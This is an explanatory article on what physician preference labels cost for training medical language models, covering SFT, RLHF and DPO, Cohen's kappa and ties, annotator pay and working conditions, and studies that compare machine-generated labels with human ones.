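# The cost of human preference data and the use of language models in place of physician annotators

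## Instruction data, preference data and how agreement is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. After its first training, on a huge body of writing, it can continue a sentence but cannot reliably answer a question, so developers train it again on smaller collections made for that purpose. These include instruction data, which pair a request with a good answer, and preference data, which mark the better of two answers to the same request. Preference data are reputed to be more expensive, especially in medicine, where the annotator (whoever picks the better answer) usually has to be a physician. Since about 2023, researchers have tried using a second language model as the annotator.

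Whether language models can replace physician annotators depends on how often their choices match those of physicians, and on how training on those choices affects a model. This section explains how training uses instruction data and preference data, and why a figure like "70% agreement" is less impressive than it sounds.

### One patient question, used twice

*How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (Nazar, 2025), a tutorial for clinicians, gives an instruction example made up of a question, a patient's notes and a written answer. A patient with high blood pressure and heart disease asks, "What lifestyle changes can I make to improve my heart health?" The notes describe a 55-year-old man who had a heart attack three years ago, takes beta-blockers and ACE inhibitors, works at a desk and smokes. The answer tells him to quit smoking, eat a Mediterranean-style diet,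 get half an hour of moderate activity a day and work on his weight.

To turn the same question into a preference pair, a developer needs two answers, usually written by a model, and someone to choose between them. Suppose the two run like this:

- **Answer A.** Stop smoking; nothing else will do as much for your heart. Eat more vegetables, fish and whole grains, and build up to 30 minutes of brisk walking a day.
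- **Answer B.** Keep taking your tablets, and ask your cardiologist before you start any new exercise. A Mediterranean diet, daily walks and losing a few kilos will all help, and so will cutting down on cigarettes.

One physician picks A because "cutting down" is weak advice for a smoker who has already had a heart attack. Another picks B because it mentions the tablets and the cardiologist. Either choice is defensible. The preference label records only which answer the physician preferred. The chosen answer need not be correct, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

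The instruction example feeds supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the written answer. The procedure goes through the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and makes each token more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the written answer and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model produces that answer, SFT minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, averaged over the dataset. Nothing in this formula marks any other answer as worse. (Nazar reserves the name SFT for further training on medical text, but most authors treat SFT and instruction tuning as the same thing.)

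Preference training uses the contrast between whole answers. From the pair above, a model can learn to favour "stop smoking" over "cutting down".

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, measured how much training on preference pairs adds to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained two small open models of the 2023–24 generation, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, first with SFT and then on preference pairs. On open-ended questions from medical board exams, Llama's accuracy rose from 7% to 28% with SFT and to 36% with the pairs, while Mistral's rose from 22% to 33% and then to 40%. On a simple task, spotting descriptions of urinary tract infection, the pairs added nothing to the gain from SFT. For the exam questions, though, the rejected answers were wrong multiple-choice options drawn at random, so no physician had weighed two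 plausible answers against each other. The experiment therefore supports training on contrasts between answers in general, but doesn't show what a physician's fine judgement contributes.

### Reward models, RLHF and DPO

The older way to use preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After SFT, developers collect labelled pairs and train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

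$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its original version, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

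Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from a known result: the best possible solution to the RLHF problem gives each answer its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Turn that around and the reward becomes a function of how far the model has moved from its starting point, plus a term that depends only on the question. In a comparison of two answers to one question that extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

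$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_w = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w)}{\pi_0(w)}, \qquad s_l = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l)}{\pi_0(l)}$$

Here $w$ is the answer to the patient's question that won and $l$ is the one that lost. $\pi_\theta(w)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the winning answer, and $\pi_0(w)$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before preference training, normally the SFT model. $s_w$ measures how much more probable the winning answer has become since preference training began, and $s_l$ does the same for the losing answer. Their difference, multiplied by $\beta$, is the margin. The function $\sigma$ turns the margin into a probability that the annotator would choose the winning answer, and the minus sign and logarithm turn a low probability into a large penalty. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average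 over all pairs. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, because a smaller shift in the probabilities is enough to make the loss small.

At the start both fractions equal 1, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes answer A twice as probable and answer B half as probable, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting. The update gives more weight to pairs whose answers the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less probable. According to Lambert, this often happens in practice, with the rejected answer's probability falling more.

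DPO is cheaper to run than classic RLHF. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that classic RLHF keeps four models in memory and DPO keeps two. It also reports that DPO is more sensitive to labeling mistakes because it fits the preference pairs directly, whereas a separate reward model can smooth over noisy labels. Label quality is therefore especially important in medicine, where much of the work uses DPO. When a language model supplies the labels, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and medical papers often use that name even when the training method is plain DPO.

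### Why a pair from an older model usually teaches less

Preference pairs are on-policy when the current version of the model being trained generates the answers. Lambert notes that people use the term more loosely for preference data, to include answers from the same family of models.

Suppose last year's model often told heart patients to take up sprinting, and physicians marked those answers down. If this year's model never gives that advice, the labels address a mistake it does not make and contain no information about its real weakness, which might be that it does not discourage smoking firmly enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same drift within a single training run, where the model's text stops resembling the preference pairs as the model changes.

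There is also a mathematical argument, which *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) makes for answers that the starting model would almost never write. DPO measures progress as the ratio of an answer's current probability to its starting probability, so when the starting probability is close to zero, a tiny increase produces a large ratio. The pair then counts as learned, and the update shrinks to nothing even though the model still hardly ever gives the better answer. This is the extreme case, and a pair from last month's version of the same model is far from it.

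The experiments mostly favour fresh pairs, made from the model's own recent answers, but there are exceptions. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, trained two multilingual models on pairs of their own answers and found that including another model's answers reduced the benefit. Yet generating new pairs throughout training did no better than generating them once at the start. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the better source of pairs depended on the model. They scored models by how often a judge preferred their answers to reference answers. Llama 3 gained 9.5 points from its own pairs and 3.1 from a fixed dataset. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 5.6 from its own pairs and 12.7 from the fixed set, while the much smaller Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own pairs. After one round of training on the fixed set, Zephyr also did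 far better with its own pairs. They argue that a model early in preference training needs variety that its own answers cannot supply.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that sampling new answers from the model during training helps most when good answers are improbable under the starting model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that raising the quality of the preferred answers improved results, while changing the rejected ones made little difference. Lambert reports that two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on preferred answers from a large Qwen model and rejected answers from a very small one, so neither set of answers was on-policy.

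An old preference pair can still be useful, especially if its better answer is excellent. But where freshness matters, physicians' labels become less useful each time the model changes, and someone has to label again. Instruction data are much less affected, because a good written answer stays good whichever model is trained to imitate it.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. In the study by Savage and colleagues, two physicians marked model answers right or wrong against an answer key and agreed on 97.2% of them. Choosing the better of two decent answers is much harder, and raw agreement on that task overstates the annotators' consistency, because two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

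Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$. The chance agreement, $p_e$, is what the two annotators would reach if each assigned labels at random, in the proportions they actually used.

Suppose two physicians judge 100 pairs like the one about heart health, and each picks A 50 times and B 50 times. They agree on 70 pairs. If they chose at random at those rates, they would be expected to both pick A on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both pick B on another 25%, so $p_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Chance alone would produce 50 matches on average, and the physicians had 20 of the 50 possible beyond that. With the same even split, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6 and 90% gives 0.8.

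Kappa falls further when physicians choose one label much more often than the other. If A always comes from a newer model and each physician picks it 80 times out of 100, chance agreement rises to 0.68, and the same 70 matches give a kappa of 0.06. Researchers can avoid this by shuffling which answer appears as A.

Papers often describe kappa in words from a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch themselves called the divisions arbitrary. In the example, one more match out of 100 would move the physicians from fair to moderate. A more useful comparison for a machine annotator is the kappa between two physicians on the same pairs. If physicians reach only 0.4 with each other, a machine that reaches 0.4 with them agrees with them about as well as a second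 physician would. A high kappa also doesn't show that the annotators are right, since they can share a mistake.

### What changes when "equal" is a permitted label

Now let the same two physicians call a pair equal. Each does so 20 times, and their 100 labels might fall out like this:

| | Second physician: A | Second physician: B | Second physician: equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: A | 27 | 6 | 7 |
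| First physician: B | 6 | 27 | 7 |
| First physician: equal | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The two physicians now agree on 60 pairs instead of 70. Chance agreement also falls, to 0.36, because there are more ways to differ, and kappa is 0.38. If a researcher instead drops every pair that either physician called equal, 66 pairs remain. The physicians agree on 54 of these (82%), and kappa is 0.64. The same judgements therefore count as "fair" agreement when ties are kept and "substantial" agreement when they are dropped, so an agreement figure means little unless the reader knows how ties were handled. Plain kappa also counts "A" against "equal" and "A" against "B" as equally serious disagreements. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for the first.

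Ties also cause problems in training, because the DPO loss needs a preferred response in each pair. Some developers prevent ties by using a rating scale with an even number of steps, which has no midpoint. Others discard them, as Llama 3's developers did with pairs of similar quality. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested the effect of keeping them. In translation and summarisation, adding near-equal pairs to ordinary DPO lowered performance and kept the model closer to its starting point. Two variants of the loss that give ties their own probability could use the same pairs without lowering performance. But Chen and colleagues chose their ties by automatic scores, so the result may not apply to pairs that a physician has judged equal.

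## Why preference labels cost more, and when they do not

A preference label takes one click, but the work behind it makes it expensive. A model has to produce two answers, an expert has to read both, and a second expert often reads them again. If the two experts disagree, a third may have to decide. Some pairs turn out to be useless, and a developer who discards ties has still paid someone to read them. When the model changes, much of the work has to be repeated.

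### The bill, part by part

Put together, the cost of a set of preference labels is roughly

$$C = R \times \frac{N}{1-q} \times \big[\,g + w\,t\,(k+d)\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of usable pairs the developer wants in each round of training, and $R$ is the number of rounds. A share $q$ of pairs will be unusable, so the developer has to start with $N/(1-q)$ pairs. Generating the two candidate answers for each pair costs $g$. Every pair goes to $k$ experts, and a share $d$ of pairs needs one more reading to settle a disagreement. Each reading takes an expert $t$ hours at an hourly wage of $w$. The formula leaves out fixed costs such as recruiting experts, training them and buying software, which can matter a lot for a small dataset.

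Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital wants 10,000 labelled pairs. Two physicians read each pair, and a third reads the 30% on which they disagree. Each reading takes 3 minutes at $100 an hour, so it costs $5. Alternatively, the hospital could ask physicians to write 10,000 answers from scratch, at 15 minutes each. The table omits the cost of generating answers by machine, which is only cents.

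| Task | Physician hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings of 10,000 pairs | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| A third reading of 3,000 pairs | 150 | $15,000 |
| All the labels together | 1,150 | $115,000 |
| Writing 10,000 answers | 2,500 | $250,000 |

A comparison can easily be cheaper than a hand-written answer. Which is cheaper depends on how long each takes, because the same physicians would do either job at the same hourly rate. Each pair needs 2.3 readings on average, so comparing is cheaper if one reading takes less than about six and a half minutes. The written answers arguably need checking too. Nazar recommends two independent reviewers for every instruction example, and two three-minute reviews of each would add $100,000.

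Discarded pairs and new rounds of labeling can make preference labels cost more than written answers. If 22% of the pairs are unusable, the price of 10,000 good ones rises from $115,000 to about $147,000. A second round of the same size brings the total to about $295,000. That is more than the cost of the written answers, which the hospital could have kept using.

### What OpenAI and Meta bought

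Some of the most detailed public figures date from 2022 and 2023. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote answers for roughly 13,000 training prompts and ranked model answers for 33,000.

The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking $K$ answers gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs, and the whole set must contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. A contractor reads nine answers to produce 36 pairs, while someone labelling 36 separate pairs would have to read 72. But the pairs overlap, so they contain less information than the same number of unrelated ones. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted (it learned the training examples too closely)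 after a single pass, so they had to keep each prompt's pairs together instead.

OpenAI also assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each, "for cost reasons". Where the researchers measured agreement, contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a second reader would have disagreed on about 27% of the pairs, close to the 30% in the illustration. In the formula's terms, OpenAI chose $k = 1$ and $d = 0$, and the disagreements went undetected into the training data as noise.

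Writing an answer does not always take 15 minutes. In InstructGPT, the answers to prompts that contractors had written themselves averaged 38 tokens, perhaps thirty words. Writing that much takes a minute or two, and carefully ranking nine answers probably takes longer. Comparing answers is faster when an answer is long or hard to write, as it usually is in medicine.

Preference labels may have a reputation for expense partly because training on them takes more computing than SFT. Preference training took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is one day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), while SFT took 4.9. Both were far below the 3,640 that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 itself, and DPO has since reduced the computing that preference training needs.

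For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote 27,540 answers and made 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for each written answer. The developers stopped commissioning written answers after carefully checking 180 examples and finding that the model's answers were often as good as the human ones. They came to praise RLHF for its "cost and time effectiveness". They argued that annotators differ a lot in how well they write and probably less in how they compare answers. People can also recognise an answer that is better than anything they could have written.

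Comparisons with a low price each can still add up to a very large bill, though. Meta's comparisons cost less in total than its written answers only if each comparison cost less than 1/51 as much as a written answer, which seems very unlikely. An average conversation in the comparison set, with one answer, ran to about 800 tokens, and the second answer added 234. Together, these are about 775 words, which take about three minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and a physician who stops to look up a drug dose would need longer. Much of the disagreement over which kind of data is expensive seems to come from confusing the price of one item with the total price of all the items developers want.

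Meta collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches so that each round of tuning could use comparisons of the latest models' answers. As the models improved, the two answers in a pair became more alike, and annotators marked more pairs as near-ties, which are less useful as labels. On test pairs where the annotator had called one answer "significantly better", Meta's safety reward model scored the same answer higher 94% of the time. Where the annotator saw a negligible difference or was unsure, it did so 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Since reading a pair costs the same in every round, each useful label costs more as the models improve.

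*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta collected new preference labels and new instruction data, and its latest models wrote some of the instruction data. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference labels gathered so far but used only the latest batches for DPO, so older labels were of little further use for DPO. Written grading criteria can be applied to any later model, which is one reason to pay physicians for those instead.

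It is hard to know whether companies still buy comparisons on this scale. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers gather such data, counts about 160,000 comparisons in Anthropic's early published datasets but finds no figures for the company's later work.

### Where instruction data come from

*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, repeats the common complaint that collecting preferences from people is "resource-consuming". Having people write answers is resource-consuming too, but developers rarely pay physicians to write 10,000 of them, so preference data can seem expensive by comparison even if comparing answers is quick. Developers take questions and answers from licensing exams, textbooks, research abstracts and patient forums, or have a model write new ones. Nazar describes one medical set, MedInstruct-52k, whose makers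 used GPT-4 to turn 167 expert-curated examples into more than 52,000. At 15 minutes each, 167 examples would take a physician 42 hours and cost about $4,200 at the illustration's rate.

The Chinese medical model Zhongjing illustrates where expert time goes as a result. For *Zhongjing*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a central part of their instruction data from about 70,000 real conversations between doctors and patients in 14 medical departments. The doctors had written their replies as part of their ordinary work, so the researchers did not have to commission them. GPT-3.5 rewrote the often terse replies in a uniform, friendly style, and the researchers checked the medical content against a database of medical facts.

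No such stock of preference labels existed. Six annotators, all medical postgraduates or practising physicians, had to rank the model's answers, four to a question, for 20,000 items. They weighed nine criteria in a fixed order of importance, with accuracy and safety at the top and a warm tone at the bottom. Two annotators ranked each set independently, and another medical expert settled any disagreement. Disagreements must have been common, because four answers can be ordered in 24 ways and a pair in only two. If each of the 20,000 items was a question with its four answers, the two annotators' readings came to 40,000 rankings, or nearly 6,700 per annotator. When a question was beyond the model's ability and all four answers were wrong, a person had to rewrite them as an admission of ignorance.

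Exam questions also have an answer key. A developer can have a model write out its reasoning, compare the final answer with the key and discard any attempt that gets it wrong, all without a physician. A choice between two decent answers has no key, so the only way to check it is to ask another physician, and $k$ and $d$ in the formula account for the cost of doing so.

Preference data can also be free if the right people are already voting. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors talk to two models at once and vote for the one they prefer. By January 2024, the site had received around 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users. Meta also trained its reward models on a million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users vote answers up or down. The developer of a medical chatbot could collect patients' votes in the same way and learn something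 useful about the chatbot's clarity and kindness. But patients often can't tell whether an answer is correct, so a developer who wants that judgement has to hire someone who can.

### UltraMedical's $20,000

The other way to reduce the cost is to have a model make the judgements. The survey of preference learning lists one general-purpose dataset with roughly a million model-generated preferences. In medicine, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 at almost every step of *UltraMedical* and put the total cost at about $20,000, mostly fees for calls to the model.

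For that money they assembled some 410,000 medical instructions, about half of them exam-style questions, with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Where a question had an answer key, they used it to filter out mistakes. For about 100,000 of the instructions they also gathered answers from eight models, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 and ranked all eight. Even if the entire $20,000 had gone on these rankings, each would have cost 20 cents. In the illustration, physicians' labels cost $11.50 for a single pair. (The makers of Hippocrates, another open medical project, spent just $120 on labels from GPT-4.)

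At such prices, discarding some pairs hardly matters. Eight answers to an instruction form 28 pairs, so 100,000 instructions could yield 2.8 million pairs. Zhang and colleagues dropped the pairs with equal scores and still had about 1.8 million.

For the test set, however, three experts, each with at least three years of research experience in biomedicine, reviewed 1,000 pairs and checked the facts with academic search engines. The researchers kept the 777 pairs on which at least two experts agreed and removed the rest because the experts disagreed, the question was faulty or both answers were wrong. At the illustration's rate, three readings of 1,000 pairs would cost $15,000, or about $19 per pair kept. Having experts check only 1,000 pairs could thus cost three quarters as much as GPT-4's work on the whole collection.

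The experts overruled GPT-4 on 163 of the 777 pairs, or 21%. This is only a rough estimate of how often GPT-4 is wrong. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs because they were easy, hard or equal in length, so the sample is not typical of the collection. The labelling screen also showed GPT-4's scores and explanations next to the answers, which probably biased the experts towards its choices.

Once a preference set like this is public, other developers can use its labels for free. Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025), in *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, used UltraMedical's set of about 103,000 samples as the medical part of the preference data for their Aloe models. They added 141,000 samples of general preferences and about 17,000 on safety. Most of their two million instruction samples also came from public datasets, and they used a Llama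 model to generate another 420,000, largely by expanding exam questions into step-by-step explanations.

Reusing labels also has drawbacks. Aloe's medical preference labels reflect GPT-4's preferences in 2024 and inherit the quirks of the original procedure. For example, when several answers tied for first place, UltraMedical counted GPT-4's answer as the winner. The pairs were also off-policy, because the answers came from models other than the ones Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues were training.

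A reward model can produce fresh preference pairs cheaply. Zhang and colleagues trained one mainly on machine-made labels and had their own models write five new answers to each of 100,000 instructions. They then paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, also using the answer key where there was one. No expert had to read anything, but the gain over ordinary DPO was small. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 75.9% accuracy on medical multiple-choice tests after SFT, 77.3% after ordinary DPO and 77.5% with the fresh pairs. These scores may understate the benefit, because multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of long answers.

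### What physicians earn and how they work

All the human costs above assume pay of $100 an hour, which is a guess, and actual pay varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily compilation of advertised pay by the job board AITraining.jobs, lists median hourly rates by platform for work in law, medicine and finance. On 4 December 2026, the medians for jobs open to US residents ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The category combines physicians with lawyers and financial experts, and the jobs include tasks besides comparing answers. At these rates, the 1,150 hours in the illustration would cost between $27,600 and $345,000.

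News reports give more precise pay figures for lawyers than for doctors. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives that rate for civil rights attorneys and notes that platforms such as Mercor also place doctors with AI companies. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (October 2026) mentions a radiologist who reportedly earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. This is an anecdote, and radiologists are among the better-paid specialists.

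Pay in China appears to be much lower, and working conditions there are better documented. A 2026 article from the Chinese health-industry outlet 健闻咨询, *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (roughly, "The doctors who train AI models can't keep going"), collects the accounts of three people who had quit, all under pseudonyms. Advertised salaries ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 yuan a month, with the highest for senior clinicians. None of them describes comparing pairs, but the same problems would arise in that work.

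One annotator spent three years tagging diagnoses, drugs and operations in patient records. The daily target rose from 150 patients to 300 while pay fell by more than half. The annotator had worked in a township clinic but had not yet taken the physician licensing exam, so "doctor" can cover a wide range of expertise in this business.

Another rater, who had recently finished a master's degree in neurosurgery, scored conversations between users and an internet company's health assistant. The job paid 13,000 yuan a month, more than twice what a community clinic had paid, or about 75 yuan (roughly $10) an hour for a normal working week. Two raters scored each conversation and argued until they agreed on a verdict, which a team leader then reviewed. The company encouraged these arguments. If raters gave too many full marks, the team leader sent the work back, so they looked for faults in answers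 they thought were good. Making the same deduction from every answer would not harm preference data, because the deductions would cancel out when two scores were compared. But if a rater invents a fault for only one of the two answers, the comparison records a false preference.

The third was a dermatologist with more than 20 years of experience, who named likely diseases from single photographs for an hourly fee. The doctors had no common standard at first, so some wrote detailed diagnoses and others a few words, and they then spent hours reconciling the results. The company didn't pay for that time, so two or three hours of work earned one hour's pay. If the hospital in the illustration paid for reconciliation on this scale, its $100,000 for two readings would rise to $200,000 or $300,000, removing most or all of the cost advantage over written answers.

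The company came back three months later with a new manager and a training course, in which labellers and reviewers agreed on a common approach. The work went faster, but the person in charge told the doctors to leave out very rare diseases, which a careful dermatologist working only from a photograph would want to list. The dermatologist suspected that rare diagnoses caused disagreements that took time to resolve, and turned the job down. If so, the company made its labels cheaper by excluding some of the knowledge it had hired senior specialists to provide.

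## Experiments that trained models on machine and human preferences

A language model can label a pair of answers for a few cents, but the saving is worthwhile only if those labels produce a good model. Measuring how often the labels agree with physicians' isn't enough to establish this, because it doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, while the trained model learns a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, even if it causes fewer errors. A more direct test is to train one model on machine labels and another on human labels, keep everything else the same, and ask people which model's answers they prefer.

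In 2023, researchers at Google compared models trained on machine preferences with models trained on human preferences, using everyday tasks. In medicine, a team from the Mayo Clinic Health System and the University of Illinois trained the same model on both kinds of feedback, one after the other, which makes their effects hard to tell apart.

### How a language model labels a pair

Training on a language model's preferences goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. In that method, a model revised its own answers to fit written principles, and a reward model learned from both human and machine preferences. The resulting assistant outperformed one trained with SFT alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues noted in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) that Anthropic had not directly compared human and machine feedback, and set out to do so.

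They used Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old. The large version labelled the pairs and the extra-small version was the model in training. Labelling a pair took four steps:

1. The prompt describes the job, often with criteria such as accuracy and coverage, and then gives the source text and both answers. It can also include a few worked examples.
2. The labelling model writes out its reasoning about which answer is better.
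3. The researchers add that reasoning to the prompt and ask for the verdict, "1" or "2". They don't wait for the model to write one. They read off the probability it gives to each of those two tokens and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
4. They repeat the whole procedure with the answers in the opposite order and average the results.

Take the pair about heart health. Suppose the labelling model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second. The average is 0.6, and this number is a soft label. A hard label would record only that A won. With a soft label $p$, the reward model minimises

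$$-\big[\,p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-p)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)\,\big]$$

The loss for $p = 0.6$ is smallest when A scores 0.41 points more than B, because $\sigma(0.41) \approx 0.6$. With a hard label, $p$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's, so training pushes the scores apart as if a near toss-up were a certain win.

The fourth step deals with position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first (or second) regardless of content. The large PaLM 2 model picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The extra-small model did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always picking the second. Averaging the scores from both orders cancels a constant bias, but it can't produce a preference based on content if the model had none. For example, if the model gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first, both answers average 0.5, and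 the scores don't show which is better.

On summaries, having the language model reason before giving its verdict raised its agreement with human labels slightly, from 76.1% to 77.5% with the simplest prompt. More elaborate methods often lowered agreement. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt cut it from 77.4% to 69.8%, and averaging over 16 randomly varied lines of reasoning also reduced it.

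With the best prompt, the model agreed with human annotators 78% of the time, while people labelling the same kind of data agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The comparison favours the model, though, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on summaries where the human annotator had been confident.

### Machine labels against human labels

The experiment covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published human preference labels for all three. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 relabel the same pairs, trained one reward model on each set of labels, and used each reward model to train a language model with reinforcement learning. Human raters then ranked the outputs, with three raters for each item.

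Models trained with reinforcement learning tend to write more, and raters tend to like longer answers. Both of the models trained this way wrote summaries more than a fifth longer than the SFT model's, so Lee and colleagues also estimated what the win rates would have been at equal length.

| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% |
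| Summaries: RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful replies: RLAIF against SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: RLHF against SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: RLAIF against RLHF | 52% | 50% |

On summaries, length explains more than half of the apparent gain over SFT. It has little effect on the comparison between machine and human labels, which gave nearly equal results on both tasks. Raters who judged each reply separately for harmlessness found 88% of the RLAIF model's replies harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. Training on both sets of labels did no better than training on the human labels alone.

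Lee and colleagues also tried the extra-small model as the annotator. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, not far above chance, yet the model trained on its labels beat SFT 68% of the time, or 59% at equal length. The large annotator's labels produced the same 59%. The reward model may have averaged out most of the noise. Or this kind of test may be too coarse to detect much worse labels, in which case a draw between machine and human labels is weaker evidence than it seems that the two are equally good.

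Another experiment suggests that label quality does matter. Lee and colleagues used two prompts to generate labels, which agreed with human preferences 76.1% and 78.0% of the time, and trained a model on each set. Raters preferred the model trained on the better labels 59% of the time (55% at equal length). Oddly, the other model's reward model predicted human choices more accurately (77.9% against 74.2%). The experiment compared only two models, so this could be due to chance.

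Machine annotators can also score each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, instead of labelling pairs in advance, which physicians could not realistically do. The scores always apply to the current model's answers, so there is no reward model to become outdated. With the extra-small annotator, raters preferred the model trained this way to the one trained with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length.

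Lee and colleagues estimate that a machine label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The machine figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices and covers two readings of an 830-token prompt, one for each order of the two summaries being compared, with 61 tokens of reasoning. The human figure uses Google Cloud's price for ordinary annotators, about 11 cents per 50 words, for a post and two summaries totaling 304 words. At the illustrative $5 a reading, a physician's label would cost more than 80 times as much as a machine label, compared with about 11 times for an ordinary annotator's.

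The draw is harder to carry over to medicine. Anyone can check a summary against the original post, but choosing between two answers about heart disease takes medical knowledge. Lee and colleagues urged "extreme caution" in medicine and law, where they thought trained human experts should remain the gold standard. Practice seems to have stayed fairly close to that advice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a review from April 2026, notes that many systems still use some human supervision to maintain quality.

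### Newer models as annotators

By 2025, much better models were available for labelling. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a large Chinese preference dataset with GPT-4's labels and checked them on 300 prompts, each with two answers from different models. Three PhD students and six language models labelled the pairs. The models scored the two answers in both orders for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, and the answer with the higher average score was labelled as preferred.

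| Annotators compared | Raw agreement |
|---|---|
| One student with another | 77% to 80% |
| GPT-4 with a student | 79% to 89% |
| One language model with another | 90% to 96% |

GPT-4 thus agreed with the students at least as well as they agreed with each other. But the students worked in computer science, and the prompts came from a catalogue of 724 university subjects, so most questions were probably outside their field. The answers came from 65 models, from very small to very large, which must have made some of the choices easy. The high agreement among the models may mean that they were all close to the right answer, or that they shared the same tastes. In that case, using six models instead of one adds little.

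Jin and colleagues also found that models trained on their data did better than models trained on other open datasets. Those datasets differed in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so the result can't be attributed to the labels.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, isolated the labelling method more carefully. They ran DPO several times, each time from the same 8-billion-parameter model and with the same instructions and number of pairs, and changed only how Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers. The starting model averaged 34.0 points across five benchmarks.

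| How the annotator judged the answers | Average after training |
|---|---|
| Scored one answer at a time, with a minimal prompt | 43.5 |
| Compared two answers, with a minimal prompt | 41.5 |
| Compared two answers and explained its choice | 41.8 |
| Compared two answers with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.2 |
| The same, with detailed guidelines for each task | 40.3 |

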